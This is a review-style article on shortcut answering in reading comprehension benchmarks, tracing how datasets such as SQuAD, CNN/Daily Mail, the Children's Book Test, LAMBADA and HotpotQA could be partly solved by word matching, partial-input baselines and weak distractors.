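# Adversarial distractors and shortcut answering in reading comprehension benchmarks

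## What do reading comprehension benchmarks measure, and what is a shortcut?

A reading comprehension benchmark is a collection of texts and questions about them, with a recorded answer to each question. Researchers give a system a question and the text it is about, and count how often the system's answers agree with the recorded ones. Most papers call the text the passage, and some call it the context or the paragraph. The exercise comes from school, and Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, trace its data-driven form to 600 reading questions for third to sixth graders that Hirschman and colleagues assembled in 1999. Collections large enough to train neural networks appeared around 2015, and by the end of 2018 the best systems scored above the human reference score on the best known of them.

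A benchmark directly measures how well answers match an answer key. Treating the score as a measure of reading assumes that reading is the only practical way to get the answers. That assumption is fair for a schoolchild but much weaker for a program trained on tens of thousands of similar questions.

### Four formats

Most benchmarks use one of four formats. Here is an invented passage, with an item in each:

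> Harl built its first lighthouse in 1871. A storm destroyed the tower nine years later, and its keeper, Ines Roth, moved to the mainland. The town then had no light until 1902, when it put up the present tower.

| Format | Item | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | After the storm, ____ left Harl. | Ines Roth |
| Extractive | When did Harl replace the lost lighthouse? | 1902 |
| Multiple choice | Why did Roth leave? (a) The town dismissed her. (b) A storm destroyed her lighthouse. (c) She disliked the new tower. | (b) |
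| Free answer | How long was Harl without a lighthouse? | 22 years |

A cloze question is a sentence with a missing word or name that the system must fill in. A program can generate these questions from existing text, which makes them quick and cheap to collect, according to *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021), a taxonomy of the field's datasets. In extractive question answering, the answer is a span, a run of consecutive words copied from the passage. Multiple-choice questions often come from real exams. RACE, one of the largest sets, has about 97,000 questions from English tests for Chinese middle and high school students. *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) describes the answer options as extra information that helps a system predict the answer, and a system may be able to answer from the options alone.

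Free answers are the least restricted and the hardest to mark. Accuracy is enough for cloze and multiple-choice items, but *A Survey on Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found no agreed measure for free answers, and researchers borrowed word-overlap scores from machine translation and summarization. The four categories also overlap, since "cloze" describes the question and the other three describe the answer. The Children's Book Test, for instance, is both cloze and multiple-choice because each gap comes with ten candidate words (Wang, 2019, *A Study of the Tasks and Models in Machine Reading Comprehension*).

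### SQuAD and its two scores

Much of the work on shortcuts uses the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), an extractive benchmark. Rajpurkar and colleagues sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 most prominent in English Wikipedia and kept the 23,215 paragraphs of at least 500 characters. Crowdworkers wrote 107,785 questions, up to five per paragraph, and highlighted the answers. To get questions in the workers' own words, the researchers put a reminder above every paragraph and disabled copy and paste. At least two more workers answered each question in the development and test sets, so that a system's answer could match any of several reference answers.

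The two standard scores are exact match and F1. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one of the references, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit. It treats the prediction and the reference as unordered bags of words and combines precision, the share of predicted words that occur in the reference, with recall, the share of reference words that occur in the prediction.

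F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that a system answers "monsoon trough" and the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough", a mismatch that occurred between human answers to SQuAD. Exact match is 0, because the strings differ. Scoring ignores "the", so the reference has four words. Both predicted words are in the reference, so precision is 2/2 = 1. They cover two of its four words, so recall is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. If another worker had highlighted just "monsoon trough", the system would score 1 on both measures, since only the best match among the references counts. The benchmark's F1 is the average over all questions, usually on a scale of 0 to 100.

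F1 can give too much credit to a wrong answer. If the reference answer is "September 1876" and a system answers "September 1976", one of the two words matches, so the system scores 0.5 even though its date is off by a century.

In the original paper, a logistic regression model reached 51.0 F1 and 40.4 exact match on the test set. It ranked candidate phrases by features such as the words their sentences shared with the question and the grammatical links between those words and the phrase. Humans reached 86.8 F1 and 77.0 exact match. Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated the human scores by comparing one worker's answer with the others', and most disagreements were about inessential words, as with the monsoon trough. The human F1 therefore mainly measures how consistently people choose the same span, not how many questions they understood. The 86.8 is for version 1.0 of the dataset; on the leaderboard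 for version 1.1, which most later papers use, human F1 is 91.2.

The regression model picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time, and most of its errors came from choosing the wrong words within that sentence. In a hand-labeled sample of 192 questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues judged that only 13.6% required combining several sentences.

### Three generations of systems

The systems in this literature fall into three generations. The first consists of attention networks such as BiDAF. *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) introduced BiDAF, which computes a similarity between every word of the passage and every word of the question. It uses these similarities to identify the relevant parts of the passage, then outputs the probability that each word starts the answer and the probability that it ends it. BiDAF scored 77.3 F1 on SQuAD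 in December 2016.

Encoder models followed in 2018 with *BERT*. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained a network on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia by hiding some of the words and having it restore them, a large-scale cloze exercise. They then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on SQuAD. An encoder model turns each passage word *i* into a vector T*ᵢ*. It learns a vector S for answer starts and a vector E for answer ends, and returns the span from *i* to *j* with the highest S·T*ᵢ* + E·T*ⱼ*. An ensemble of BERT models reached 93.2 F1 on SQuAD 1.1, two points above the human score.

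Large language models such as GPT-3 generate an answer word by word from a prompt containing the passage and the question, rather than selecting a span of the passage. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 at most a few dozen solved examples in the prompt and did no fine-tuning. They argued, as one reason for this, that a model is more likely to exploit accidental patterns when it is more powerful and its training data is narrower, and a single benchmark's training set is narrow. A prompt without examples keeps the model from learning such patterns from the benchmark's training set, though it could still have learned them from its pretraining text.

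### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer on most items of a dataset without the reading those items were meant to test. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) describes a shortcut as a correlation in the data that lets a model score well without acquiring all the intended knowledge.

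Ines Roth is the only person in the Harl passage, so a system that answers every "who" question with a person's name will get "Who moved to the mainland?" right without using the words "moved" and "mainland". *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example, a question about when a magazine came out. The intended solution requires recognizing that "come out" and "begun" describe the same event and that three different phrases refer to the same magazine, but a system can skip both steps because "September 1876" is the only date in the passage.

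Another shortcut is to look for the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Ho and colleagues cite a SQuAD question about what one must find to tell whether a geological fault is normal or thrust. One sentence in the passage begins "Finding the key bed" and continues in almost the same words as the question, so a reader can answer "the key bed" without knowing what a key bed is.

Both rules fail once the passage contains a distractor, such as a second date or a second sentence with the same words. Scores fell steeply when researchers added misleading sentences to SQuAD passages. A careful editor would still pass the magazine question, because the weakness shows only across many examples. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, observe that people check examples one at a time, while a model in training picks up whatever recurs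 across thousands of them.

### A solvable dataset and a model that uses the shortcut

Papers on this subject often conflate the claim that a shortcut can solve a dataset with the claim that a given model relies on that shortcut, although the evidence for each is different.

To test whether a dataset can be solved by a shortcut, researchers usually remove part of the input, such as the passage, then train and test a new model on what remains. A high score means that much of the dataset can be solved without the missing part, but a low score does not prove that the dataset is free of shortcuts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this on natural language inference, a related task in which a system decides whether one sentence (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. They planted a code word in each sentence so that the two code words together revealed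 the label but neither did alone. A model given only one sentence can do no better than chance on such data, even though a model given both can score perfectly by using the code words, without understanding either sentence. Real data contained a similar shortcut. A BERT-based model scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding only the last noun of the premise, which would tell a person almost nothing, raised the score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items the model had previously missed.

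None of this shows what a model does when it has the whole input. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this, again on sentence pairs. RoBERTa, an encoder model, scored 70% with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger then took 300 pairs that simple models could mostly label correctly without properly using the premise, and rewrote the premises so that the correct label changed. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept giving the old label, but the RoBERTa model that saw both sentences gave the new one in about three-quarters of cases.

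That paper's title somewhat overstates its results. Accuracy on the rewritten pairs was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of label change, but 42% when a neutral pair was rewritten so that the premise supports the hypothesis. The average over the six, about 73%, is well below the 91% on ordinary pairs. Some of that gap may exist because the rewritten pairs are harder, and some probably reflects reliance on the pattern. Srikanth and Rudinger seem right to conclude, more modestly, that a high score on partial input is a warning that a model might be ignoring the rest, not proof that it is.

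Lai and colleagues built a reading comprehension test that separates the two claims. They took "who", "when" and "where" questions from SQuAD and reworded them by machine translation so that they no longer closely matched the answer sentence. Each question had a challenging version, which kept the full passage with at least one rival answer of the right type, and a shortcut version, which left out the sentences with rivals. For example, one question is about when Luther graduated. The full passage includes both 1501, when he entered the University of Erfurt, and 1506, when he received his master's degree, but the shortcut version includes only 1506. By their definition, a model has learned the shortcut if it gets most of the shortcut versions right and does worse on the challenging ones.

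BiDAF scored 69 F1 on challenging questions when it was trained only on challenging questions, but 55 when 90% of its training questions were shortcut versions. Its score on shortcut questions changed little. How heavily the network relied on the shortcut therefore depended on its training data. This is partly because the shortcut is easier to learn. BERT needed about 250 training steps to reach 90 F1 on shortcut questions and 350 on challenging ones. Lai and colleagues suggest that once the shortcut answers nearly everything in the training set, too few errors remain for the model to learn a better method. The datasets were small and synthetic, and the rewording sometimes failed. Of 36 answerable challenging questions that Lai and colleagues checked by hand, 30 required recognizing a paraphrase. The results fit a more general finding by Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut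 Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, that models that have learned a shortcut can match humans on questions where it works but do worse where it fails.

Recent language models can succeed on partial input in ways that are not obviously cheating. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, the answer options of knowledge tests without the questions. All scored well above chance, with GPT-5 reaching 55.7% on a set of school science questions. Some of the written reasoning was shallow. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini correctly chose the engine because it was the only option that does not belong in a kitchen. Often, though, the models tried to infer the missing question. When they did this on the science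 set, their guess matched the real question for 83% of their correct answers and 9% of their wrong ones. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning is only weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, but they have a fair case that some of this success draws on the knowledge the tests were meant to measure. That defense is weaker for a reading test, because a model that reconstructs the question and answers it from general knowledge has not read the passage.

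## Why were the first large fill-in-the-blank datasets easier than they looked?

Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues already wanted to keep general knowledge out of reading tests when they set out, in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015), to collect enough questions to train neural networks. Earlier collections of real text held only hundreds of examples. CNN and the Daily Mail printed a few summary bullet points with each online article. The researchers deleted the name of a person, place, organization or other entity from a bullet point and used the rest as a cloze question about the article. Repeating this across 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 from the Daily Mail gave them over a million questions without anyone having to write one. The average article had nearly 800 words and about 26 different names to choose from.

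### Why the names became markers

Some of these questions could be answered with little or no help from the article. One Daily Mail headline was about a high-tech bra "that helps you beat breast ___", and a program that had only counted word sequences in the newspaper would fill in "cancer". To prevent this, Hermann and colleagues used software to group all mentions of the same entity (coreference resolution) and replaced each group with a marker such as @entity4. They reshuffled the numbers every time a model loaded an item, so that no marker could acquire a fixed meaning. One question was which producer would not press charges against the television host Jeremy Clarkson. Anyone who followed the news in 2015 could name Oisin Tymon from memory, but in the anonymized version the answer is entity 193, and only the article links that number to the incident. Hermann and colleagues concluded that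 scores on their data "truly" measure reading comprehension.

That claim was too strong, because the markers blocked outside knowledge but left every clue inside the article in place. Choosing the marker that occurred most often was right for 33.2% of the CNN test questions, compared with about 4% for a random pick. A word-distance rule, which lined up the gap with each marker in turn and chose the one with the question's other words closest by, was right for 50.9%. The best of the researchers' neural networks scored 63.8%. The word-distance rule worked because bullet points often reuse the article's wording, as Hermann and colleagues themselves noticed. For example, one question says that Tom Hanks is friends with somebody's manager, Scooter Brown, and the article says that he is "good friends with Scooter Brown, manager for Carly Rae Jepson".

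### Twenty sentences of story and a five-word window

Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *The Goldilocks Principle*, made a similar test from 108 out-of-copyright children's books. Each item in their Children's Book Test has 21 consecutive sentences. The first 20 are the passage, and the 21st is missing one word, which the system must pick from ten options. The missing word is a name, a common noun, a verb or a preposition, and the wrong options are usually words of the same type from the same text. In one item, Mr. Baxter warns a new teacher, Esther, that Mr. Cropper is sly and dislikes female teachers. Cropper then drives her home and is charming. The last sentence is "She thought that Mr. ___ had exaggerated matters a little", and the answer is Baxter.

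That item takes some reading, but many others do not. Language models predicted missing verbs and prepositions very well from nearby words, so later work mostly used names and common nouns. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, found that a model given only the last of the 20 sentences did about as well on most of the test as it did with all 20.

For every occurrence of a candidate answer, Hill and colleagues' best system stored a five-word window containing the candidate and the two words on either side. It took a similar window around the gap in the question and ignored the rest of the question. The network learned a vector for each word in each of the five positions, scored how well each stored window matched the question's window, and added up the scores for each candidate. It reached 66.8% accuracy on CNN, three points better than the best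 network of Hermann and colleagues, which processed the whole article and question.

Hill and colleagues took this to show that short chunks of text are the most useful unit for a model to store. The result also implies that most questions do not depend on following the story, since two words on either side of a name are enough to answer two-thirds of them. The matching was extremely local, though not purely literal, because learned vectors can bring related words together.

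### A classifier with eight features

Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, interpreted the window result in this second way. They suspected that Hermann and colleagues had compared their networks with weak conventional systems, so they built a stronger one. It describes each candidate marker by eight features and learns from the training data how to combine them to rank the right marker first. To see which features mattered, they removed one at a time and measured accuracy on CNN's development set.

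| Feature of a candidate marker | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|
| (all eight features kept) | 67.1 |
| Whether the one or two words beside it match those beside the gap (n-gram match) | 60.5 |
| How often it occurs in the passage | 63.7 |
| How close the question's other words are to it | 65.4 |
| Whether it has the same grammatical link to the same word as the gap | 65.6 |
| Where it first occurs in the passage | 65.9 |
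| Whether it shares a sentence with a name or verb from the question | 66.0 |
| Whether it occurs in the question | 67.0 |
| Whether it occurs in the passage | 67.1 |

The full classifier scored 67.9% on the CNN test set, above Hermann and colleagues' best network (63.8%) and the window network (66.8%). On the Daily Mail it scored 68.3%, slightly below an earlier network's 69.0%. N-gram match mattered most, and the system probably relied on matching words even more than the table shows, because word distance and the grammatical feature can partly substitute for n-gram match.

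For example, one CNN question reads, "it's clear @entity0 is leaning toward @placeholder, says an expert who monitors @entity0". In the relevant sentence, @entity116, an observer of @entity0, recently "told @entity3, it's clear @entity0 is leaning toward @entity60 in terms of doctrine". That sentence contains three candidates besides @entity0, which is already in the question.

- **N-gram match.** The words before the gap are "leaning toward". Only @entity60 has the same two words before it. The other two share at most the comma that follows the gap.
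- **Word distance.** The sentence repeats "clear", "@entity0" and "leaning" from the question. Counting punctuation and "'s" as words, these are on average 3.7 words from @entity60, 5.3 from @entity3 and 13.7 from @entity116.
- **Shared sentence.** All three occur alongside @entity0 and "leaning", so this feature does not separate them.
- **Grammar.** Only @entity60 depends on "leaning toward", as the gap does.

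Frequency and first position depend on the rest of the article, but the other evidence already favors @entity60. The classifier has no information about whether @entity60 is a country, a party or a person, or what it means to lean toward it. It would do just as well if the same nonsense word replaced "leaning" in both the article and the bullet point.

### What was left to get right

Chen and colleagues also trained a neural network, simplified from one by Hermann and colleagues. It turns the question into a vector q and each passage word, read in context, into a vector pᵢ. It gives each word a weight αᵢ = softmaxᵢ(qᵀWpᵢ), where W is a learned matrix and the softmax makes the weights sum to 1. It then chooses the marker that scores highest given the weighted sum Σαᵢpᵢ. It answered 73.6% of CNN questions and 76.6% of Daily Mail questions correctly, the best results at the time.

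To find out what it took to reach these scores, the researchers sorted 100 randomly chosen CNN items by hand, putting each in the first category that fitted. They then counted how many their two systems got right.

| Category | Items | Classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match of the words around the gap | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Paraphrase of a single sentence | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Partial clue, such as some shared words | 19 | 14 | 17 |
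| Several sentences needed | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Coreference error in the data | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 74 |

Chen and colleagues found that only two questions in 100 required several sentences, though Hermann and colleagues had believed that most did. Paraphrases were three times as common as the easiest group of questions, which includes the "leaning toward" question. In one paraphrase, the question says that somebody "says he understands why" a player will skip his tournament, while in the article the organizer recounts a phone call from the player, so exact matching fails. The neural network's lead over the classifier comes mainly from such items, so it had learned to recognize some different wordings of the same fact. But it only had to find and match one sentence, which is much easier than understanding an article.

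The last two rows show why Chen and colleagues saw little room for progress. The network correctly answered 70 of the 75 items that they considered answerable, and 21 of its 26 errors were on the other 25. Better reading would not fix most of those errors, because they came from the way software had prepared the data. In one item, a rapper cancels a show for @entity280, but the article calls the same organization @entity249 because the coreference software had failed to connect the two names. Hermann and colleagues had found a similar case, in which "Kate Middleton" and "The Duchess of Cambridge" got different markers and their network was marked wrong for choosing the other one. Anonymization made other items ambiguous. In one, the answer is the name that goes with a plane crash, and the article has several marked people aboard and several marked places nearby. A reader who could see the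 names might well know what the crash is called.

With a sample of 100, the 25% figure has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and the categories are the researchers' own judgments. Still, later scores fit the estimate fairly well. Seven networks from 2016 in a table by Seo and colleagues scored between 72.9% and 74.7% on CNN, and in 2018 Kaushik and Lipton got 77.8% from a later version of one of them. A system can score a few points above 75% by guessing some of the faulty items correctly.

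Kaushik and Lipton suspected that such problems go unnoticed because a program can produce a cloze dataset and many papers can use it without anyone spending much time reading the items. Even so, they defended the markers. Among the cloze datasets they tested, performance dropped most on CNN when systems could not see the question or the passage.

### Two attempts at repair

In *Who did What*, Onishi, Wang and colleagues (2016) tried to keep the wording of the question from matching that of the passage. They took the first sentence of one news article, deleted a person's name and any description attached to it, and searched for a different article about the same events to serve as the passage. They rejected passages with a sentence that shared more than 78% of its words with the question. The answer options are the people named in the passage, usually three or four.

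Onishi and colleagues also filtered out questions that simple rules could solve. Choosing the first person mentioned was right 60% of the time, and choosing the most frequent one 61%. Two other rules relied on word statistics from a large news collection. They grouped the questions by which of the four rules solved them, then calculated what share of each group to keep so that every rule's accuracy fell to about chance, 32%, while removing as few questions as possible. Even so, they removed 49.9% of the questions.

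Two annotators solved 84 of 100 sampled questions. Systems did much worse on the new data than on CNN, despite having far fewer names to choose from. The network of Chen and colleagues fell from 73% to 64%, and the Gated-Attention Reader fell from 74% to 57%. Onishi and colleagues point out that the Gated-Attention Reader adds up its evidence over every occurrence of a name, so it benefits when the answer is the most frequent name. This plausibly explains its larger drop, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the Chen network ran on an anonymized version of the new data and the Gated-Attention Reader did not.

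Onishi and colleagues kept the real names so that systems could use outside knowledge, but this again made some questions answerable without the passage. For example, a football fan could answer the question that asks which player Tottenham might sell if "the Bulgaria striker" is unhappy, with Robbie Keane and Dimitar Berbatov as the options. Other shortcuts also remained after four were removed, since Kaushik and Lipton's version of the Gated-Attention Reader still scored 52.2% without the real question.

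LAMBADA used human readers to filter its passages. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, objected that people could often guess the missing word in the Children's Book Test from the last sentence alone, and in about a fifth of cases could not guess it even with the story. They wanted passages whose missing word people could guess only with the wider context, so they took excerpts of about five sentences from unpublished novels and asked for the final word. First they discarded any passage where one of four language models gave the right word a probability of 0.00175 or more. Then two people in a row had to guess the word from the whole passage, and up to ten others, with three guesses each, had to fail when they saw only the last sentence. About one passage in 25 passed, leaving 10,022 passages at a cost of $1.24 each.

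One surviving passage describes a courtyard full of people dancing to a jig and ends "Aside from writing, I've always loved ___". None of the five language models that Paperno and colleagues tested got more than 0.1% of such items right, although one scored 21.9% on unfiltered passages from the same novels. The near-zero scores exaggerate the difficulty. Paperno and colleagues acknowledge that standard language models were bound to fail, because the first filter had removed the passages that models of that kind could easily complete.

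The human filtering also raised the share of LAMBADA items in which the missing word occurs earlier in the passage, from less than 15% to more than 80%. Other researchers soon recast the task as choosing a word from the passage, which *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019) describes as the usual setting for LAMBADA. By 2018, a system limited to words in the passage had reached 59% accuracy.

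### What became of the format

Larger language models then overtook these systems without training on either test. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reported that GPT-2 chose the right common noun in 93.3% of Children's Book Test items and the right name in 89.1%. These scores are from the development set, because one of the books in the test set, *The Jungle Book*, was in GPT-2's training data. Hill and colleagues had measured human accuracy at 81.6% for both, but that figure was probably too low. When *Embracing data abundance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2016) tested people on 100 items that the paper's best system had missed, they solved 66% of those with names and 82% of those with nouns.

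On LAMBADA, GPT-2 scored 52.7%. Most of its errors were words that could sensibly continue the sentence but not end it, and barring very common function words raised the score to 63.2%. A year later, Brown and colleagues showed GPT-3 a few solved fill-in-the-blank examples, from which it could infer that the answer should be exactly one word. It scored 86.4%, level with an earlier estimate of 86% for humans. It is hard to say how much of this progress came from better reading. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) cites an estimate by GPT-3's developers that 57% of the LAMBADA test items were in its training data. The same paper reports that another model, T0, scored 27.8% on the official dataset and 40.5% on the variant used for GPT-3.

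Dataset builders had meanwhile begun to favor questions written by people. *NewsQA* (2016) also used CNN articles but gave no list of candidates and often required answers of several words, and SQuAD appeared the same year. The cloze question survived as a way to train models, as in BERT, and more recently as a test of memory. Hermann and colleagues had replaced names so that a model could not answer from memory, but these later tests choose passages where memory is almost the only way to answer. *Speak, Memory* (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 short excerpts from novels, each with its only name removed. A person using only the excerpt got 0% right, and always guessing "Mary" got 0.6%, so a model that fills in the names correctly has very likely memorized the book. *OWL* (2025) extended the method to translations.

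## How many questions can be answered with part of the input missing?

Chen and colleagues found the weaknesses of the CNN questions by designing features and sorting items by hand. Training a system on partial input takes less work and doesn't require guessing what the shortcut is. Kaushik and Lipton did this with five datasets in 2018, after noticing that papers introducing datasets often omitted such a test.

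### Scrambling half of the input

They kept each network's design and changed only the data. For the passage-only baseline, they paired each passage and its answer with a random question. For the question-only baseline, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them, because these networks can only choose an answer that occurs in the text. They used the Gated-Attention Reader for the cloze datasets below and QANet, a leading network from just before BERT, for SQuAD.

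| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names (%) | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 | 10 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns (%) | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 | 10 |
| CNN (%) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 | about 4 |
| Who did What (%) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 | about 32 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 | – |

On the Children's Book Test, a model given only the sentence with the gap and the ten options got half of the names right. That score is higher than 16 of the 19 results that Hill and colleagues had reported for names, most of them from systems that had the story. On verbs and prepositions, a weaker memory network did slightly better without the story (55.7% and 56.9%) than with it (52.5% and 55.2%).

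In Who did What, the passage mattered more than the question. Even after Onishi and colleagues filtered the dataset, a network given the passage but not the question chose the right person 52.2% of the time. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that the network had memorized facts about particular people, which CNN prevents by replacing names with markers. On CNN, the passage-only score was 38.3%, only five points better than always choosing the most frequent marker.

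The fifth dataset was bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks whose stories and questions come from templates with a vocabulary of about 150 words. Passage-only networks scored at least 50% on 14 of the tasks, and 100% on one. On another task, a question-only network got 91%, against 93% with the full input. Some of the other comparisons are less informative because the full-input score is poor. On task 3, the network scored 60% without the question and 39% with it, so the full version had evidently failed to learn the task.

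### Why the SQuAD scores were so low

Kaushik and Lipton concluded that SQuAD was "an unusually carefully-designed" dataset, but its answer format explains much of the result. A cloze item in the Children's Book Test has ten options, while a 100-word SQuAD passage contains 5,050 possible answer spans. A system also cannot select a span without a passage, so in the question-only version it had to find the answer among random words.

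SQuAD also limits how high the passage-only score can be. It has an average of 4.6 questions per paragraph, mostly with different answers, so a system given only the passage can be right only about a fifth of the time. QANet's exact match of 10.9% is about half of that maximum.

A system that looks for the sentence sharing the most words with the question needs both the question and the passage, so neither baseline can detect it, even though it could do well on the intact dataset. Feng and colleagues cite the verdict on SQuAD as an example of reading too much into a low partial-input score. Later work that damaged the passage instead of removing it made SQuAD look worse. According to *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2019), a system still scored 80.7 on SQuAD when the passage kept only its content words, compared with about 91.5 on intact text.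 Its score fell to 35.9 when all the words in the passage were shuffled, so it did depend on some local structure.

Many questions in the Children's Book Test and in some bAbI tasks can therefore be answered without the passage. SQuAD questions need the passage, but answering them often takes little understanding of it.

### Is the last sentence of a story enough?

Kaushik and Lipton found that the last sentence of a Children's Book Test story is about as useful as all 20, but this result comes from a weak network. Their memory network, which stored whole sentences, got 22.6% of the names right with all 20 sentences and 22.8% with one, while their Gated-Attention Reader got 74.9% on the same items. Because the memory network learned so little from the full story, removing most of the story could lower its accuracy only slightly.

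Results for the other word types were mixed. Cutting the story to one sentence lowered the score on common nouns from 31.6% to 24.8% and on verbs from 48.8% to 45.0%, but raised it on prepositions from 34.1% to 37.9%. The Gated-Attention Reader, a better network, lost 24 points on names without the story, so it clearly used the story. Kaushik and Lipton reported the last-sentence test only for the memory network, so we don't know how much of the Gated-Attention Reader's benefit came from the last sentence.

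### HotpotQA and questions that should need two passages

Multi-hop questions should be harder to answer from part of the input, since each is meant to require facts from two or more passages. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected 112,779 such questions for *HotpotQA* by showing crowdworkers the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles and asking for a question that required both.

Most questions in HotpotQA are bridge questions, such as "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" A reader must first work out that this is Thom Yorke, who links the two paragraphs needed to answer the question, and then find his date of birth. The rest are comparison questions, such as which of two basketball players has played for more teams. In the standard version, a system gets the two paragraphs shown to the crowdworker who wrote the question, plus eight distractor paragraphs that a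 keyword search returned for the question. In a harder version, the system has to search all of Wikipedia.

Yang and colleagues tried to keep single-paragraph questions out of the test. They identified workers who mostly wrote such questions and put those workers' 18,089 questions in the training set. For the development and test sets, they used only questions their own network could not answer with confidence. They judged that about 6% of a sample of 100 questions from these sets needed only one of the two paragraphs. Their network scored 59.0 F1 on the test set, and a crowdworker scored 91.4 on a sample.

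### Answering from one paragraph

Three papers in 2019 found that far more than 6% of the questions could be answered without connecting two paragraphs. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a BERT system that processes each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it proposes an answer and estimates the probability that the paragraph doesn't contain one. It then returns the answer from the paragraph least likely to lack one. This system scored 67.1 F1 on the development set, close to the 69.8 that the best leaderboard system had scored on the test set by March 2019.

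One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. One paragraph says that the reserve protects bonobos, and another says that people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a system can answer without using the paragraph about the reserve. When Min and colleagues kept only five words of each question, starting with the question word, their system still scored 52.1 F1.

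People can also answer questions with part of the input missing. Graduate students scored 87.4 F1 on 200 bridge questions when they had all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.1 when Min and colleagues withheld one of the two paragraphs supposedly needed for the answer. The researchers then sorted 100 bridge questions by what a reader needs to answer them.

| What the reader needs | Share | Example |
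|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught; several universities appear |
| One, because the distractors are weak | 35% | The government post of an actress in a certain film; only one actress held such a post |
| One, because part of the question is redundant | 26% | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, with a needless description of his career |
| One, because the question is simple | 8% | The release date of an album |

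The other 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. Part of the gap between this table and Yang and colleagues' 6% comes from the distractor paragraphs. The crowdworkers never saw these paragraphs, so they could not know that only one actress in the final set would have a government post. But 34% of the questions needed just one paragraph regardless of the distractors, so the two groups must also have applied different standards. Yang and colleagues may have counted a question as multi-hop if its intended solution used both paragraphs, even when a reader could ignore half of the question.

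Comparison questions were harder to answer from a single paragraph. On the 81% of them that require or may require both paragraphs, the single-paragraph system scored between 54 and 56 F1, close to chance for a choice between two answers.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a network that scored each sentence separately and picked the one most likely to contain the answer. It was right for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random pick. One question asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. Answering it should require finding out the company's name, but the sentence with the answer also contains the words "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office". Chen and Durrett note that the 57.2% may overstate how many questions such a network could answer, because the right sentence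 sometimes contains several plausible answers.

Chen and Durrett also showed how much the format matters. When they turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test, with nine names from the paragraphs as wrong options, a network given no paragraphs scored 68.0%, and a version of BiDAF given the paragraphs scored 70.0%. They chose the wrong options at random, so better ones might have widened the gap. But they found much the same on WikiHop, a multi-hop dataset that is multiple-choice by design. Their network scored 59.7% without the passages, while three published systems scored between 56.0% and 64.8% with them.

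### Do systems with the full input take the shortcut?

Min and colleagues and Chen and Durrett tested systems that could not combine information from different paragraphs. The scores show that many HotpotQA questions can be answered without that step, but they do not show that an ordinary system skips it. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) notes that a high score also does not identify the clue that made it possible.

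Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found that 26 of 50 bridge questions could be answered through a shortcut. One question asks what a football organization, the IFFHS, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper", and no other paragraph mentions an IFFHS vote that year, so a system can answer without identifying the father. Jiang and Bansal made such shortcuts ambiguous by replacing some distractor paragraphs with altered copies of the answer paragraph, then tested an ordinary system on the altered questions. For the Schmeichel question, a copy says that somebody else was "World's Best Defender". They checked 50 altered items and found no copies that contradicted the original answer.

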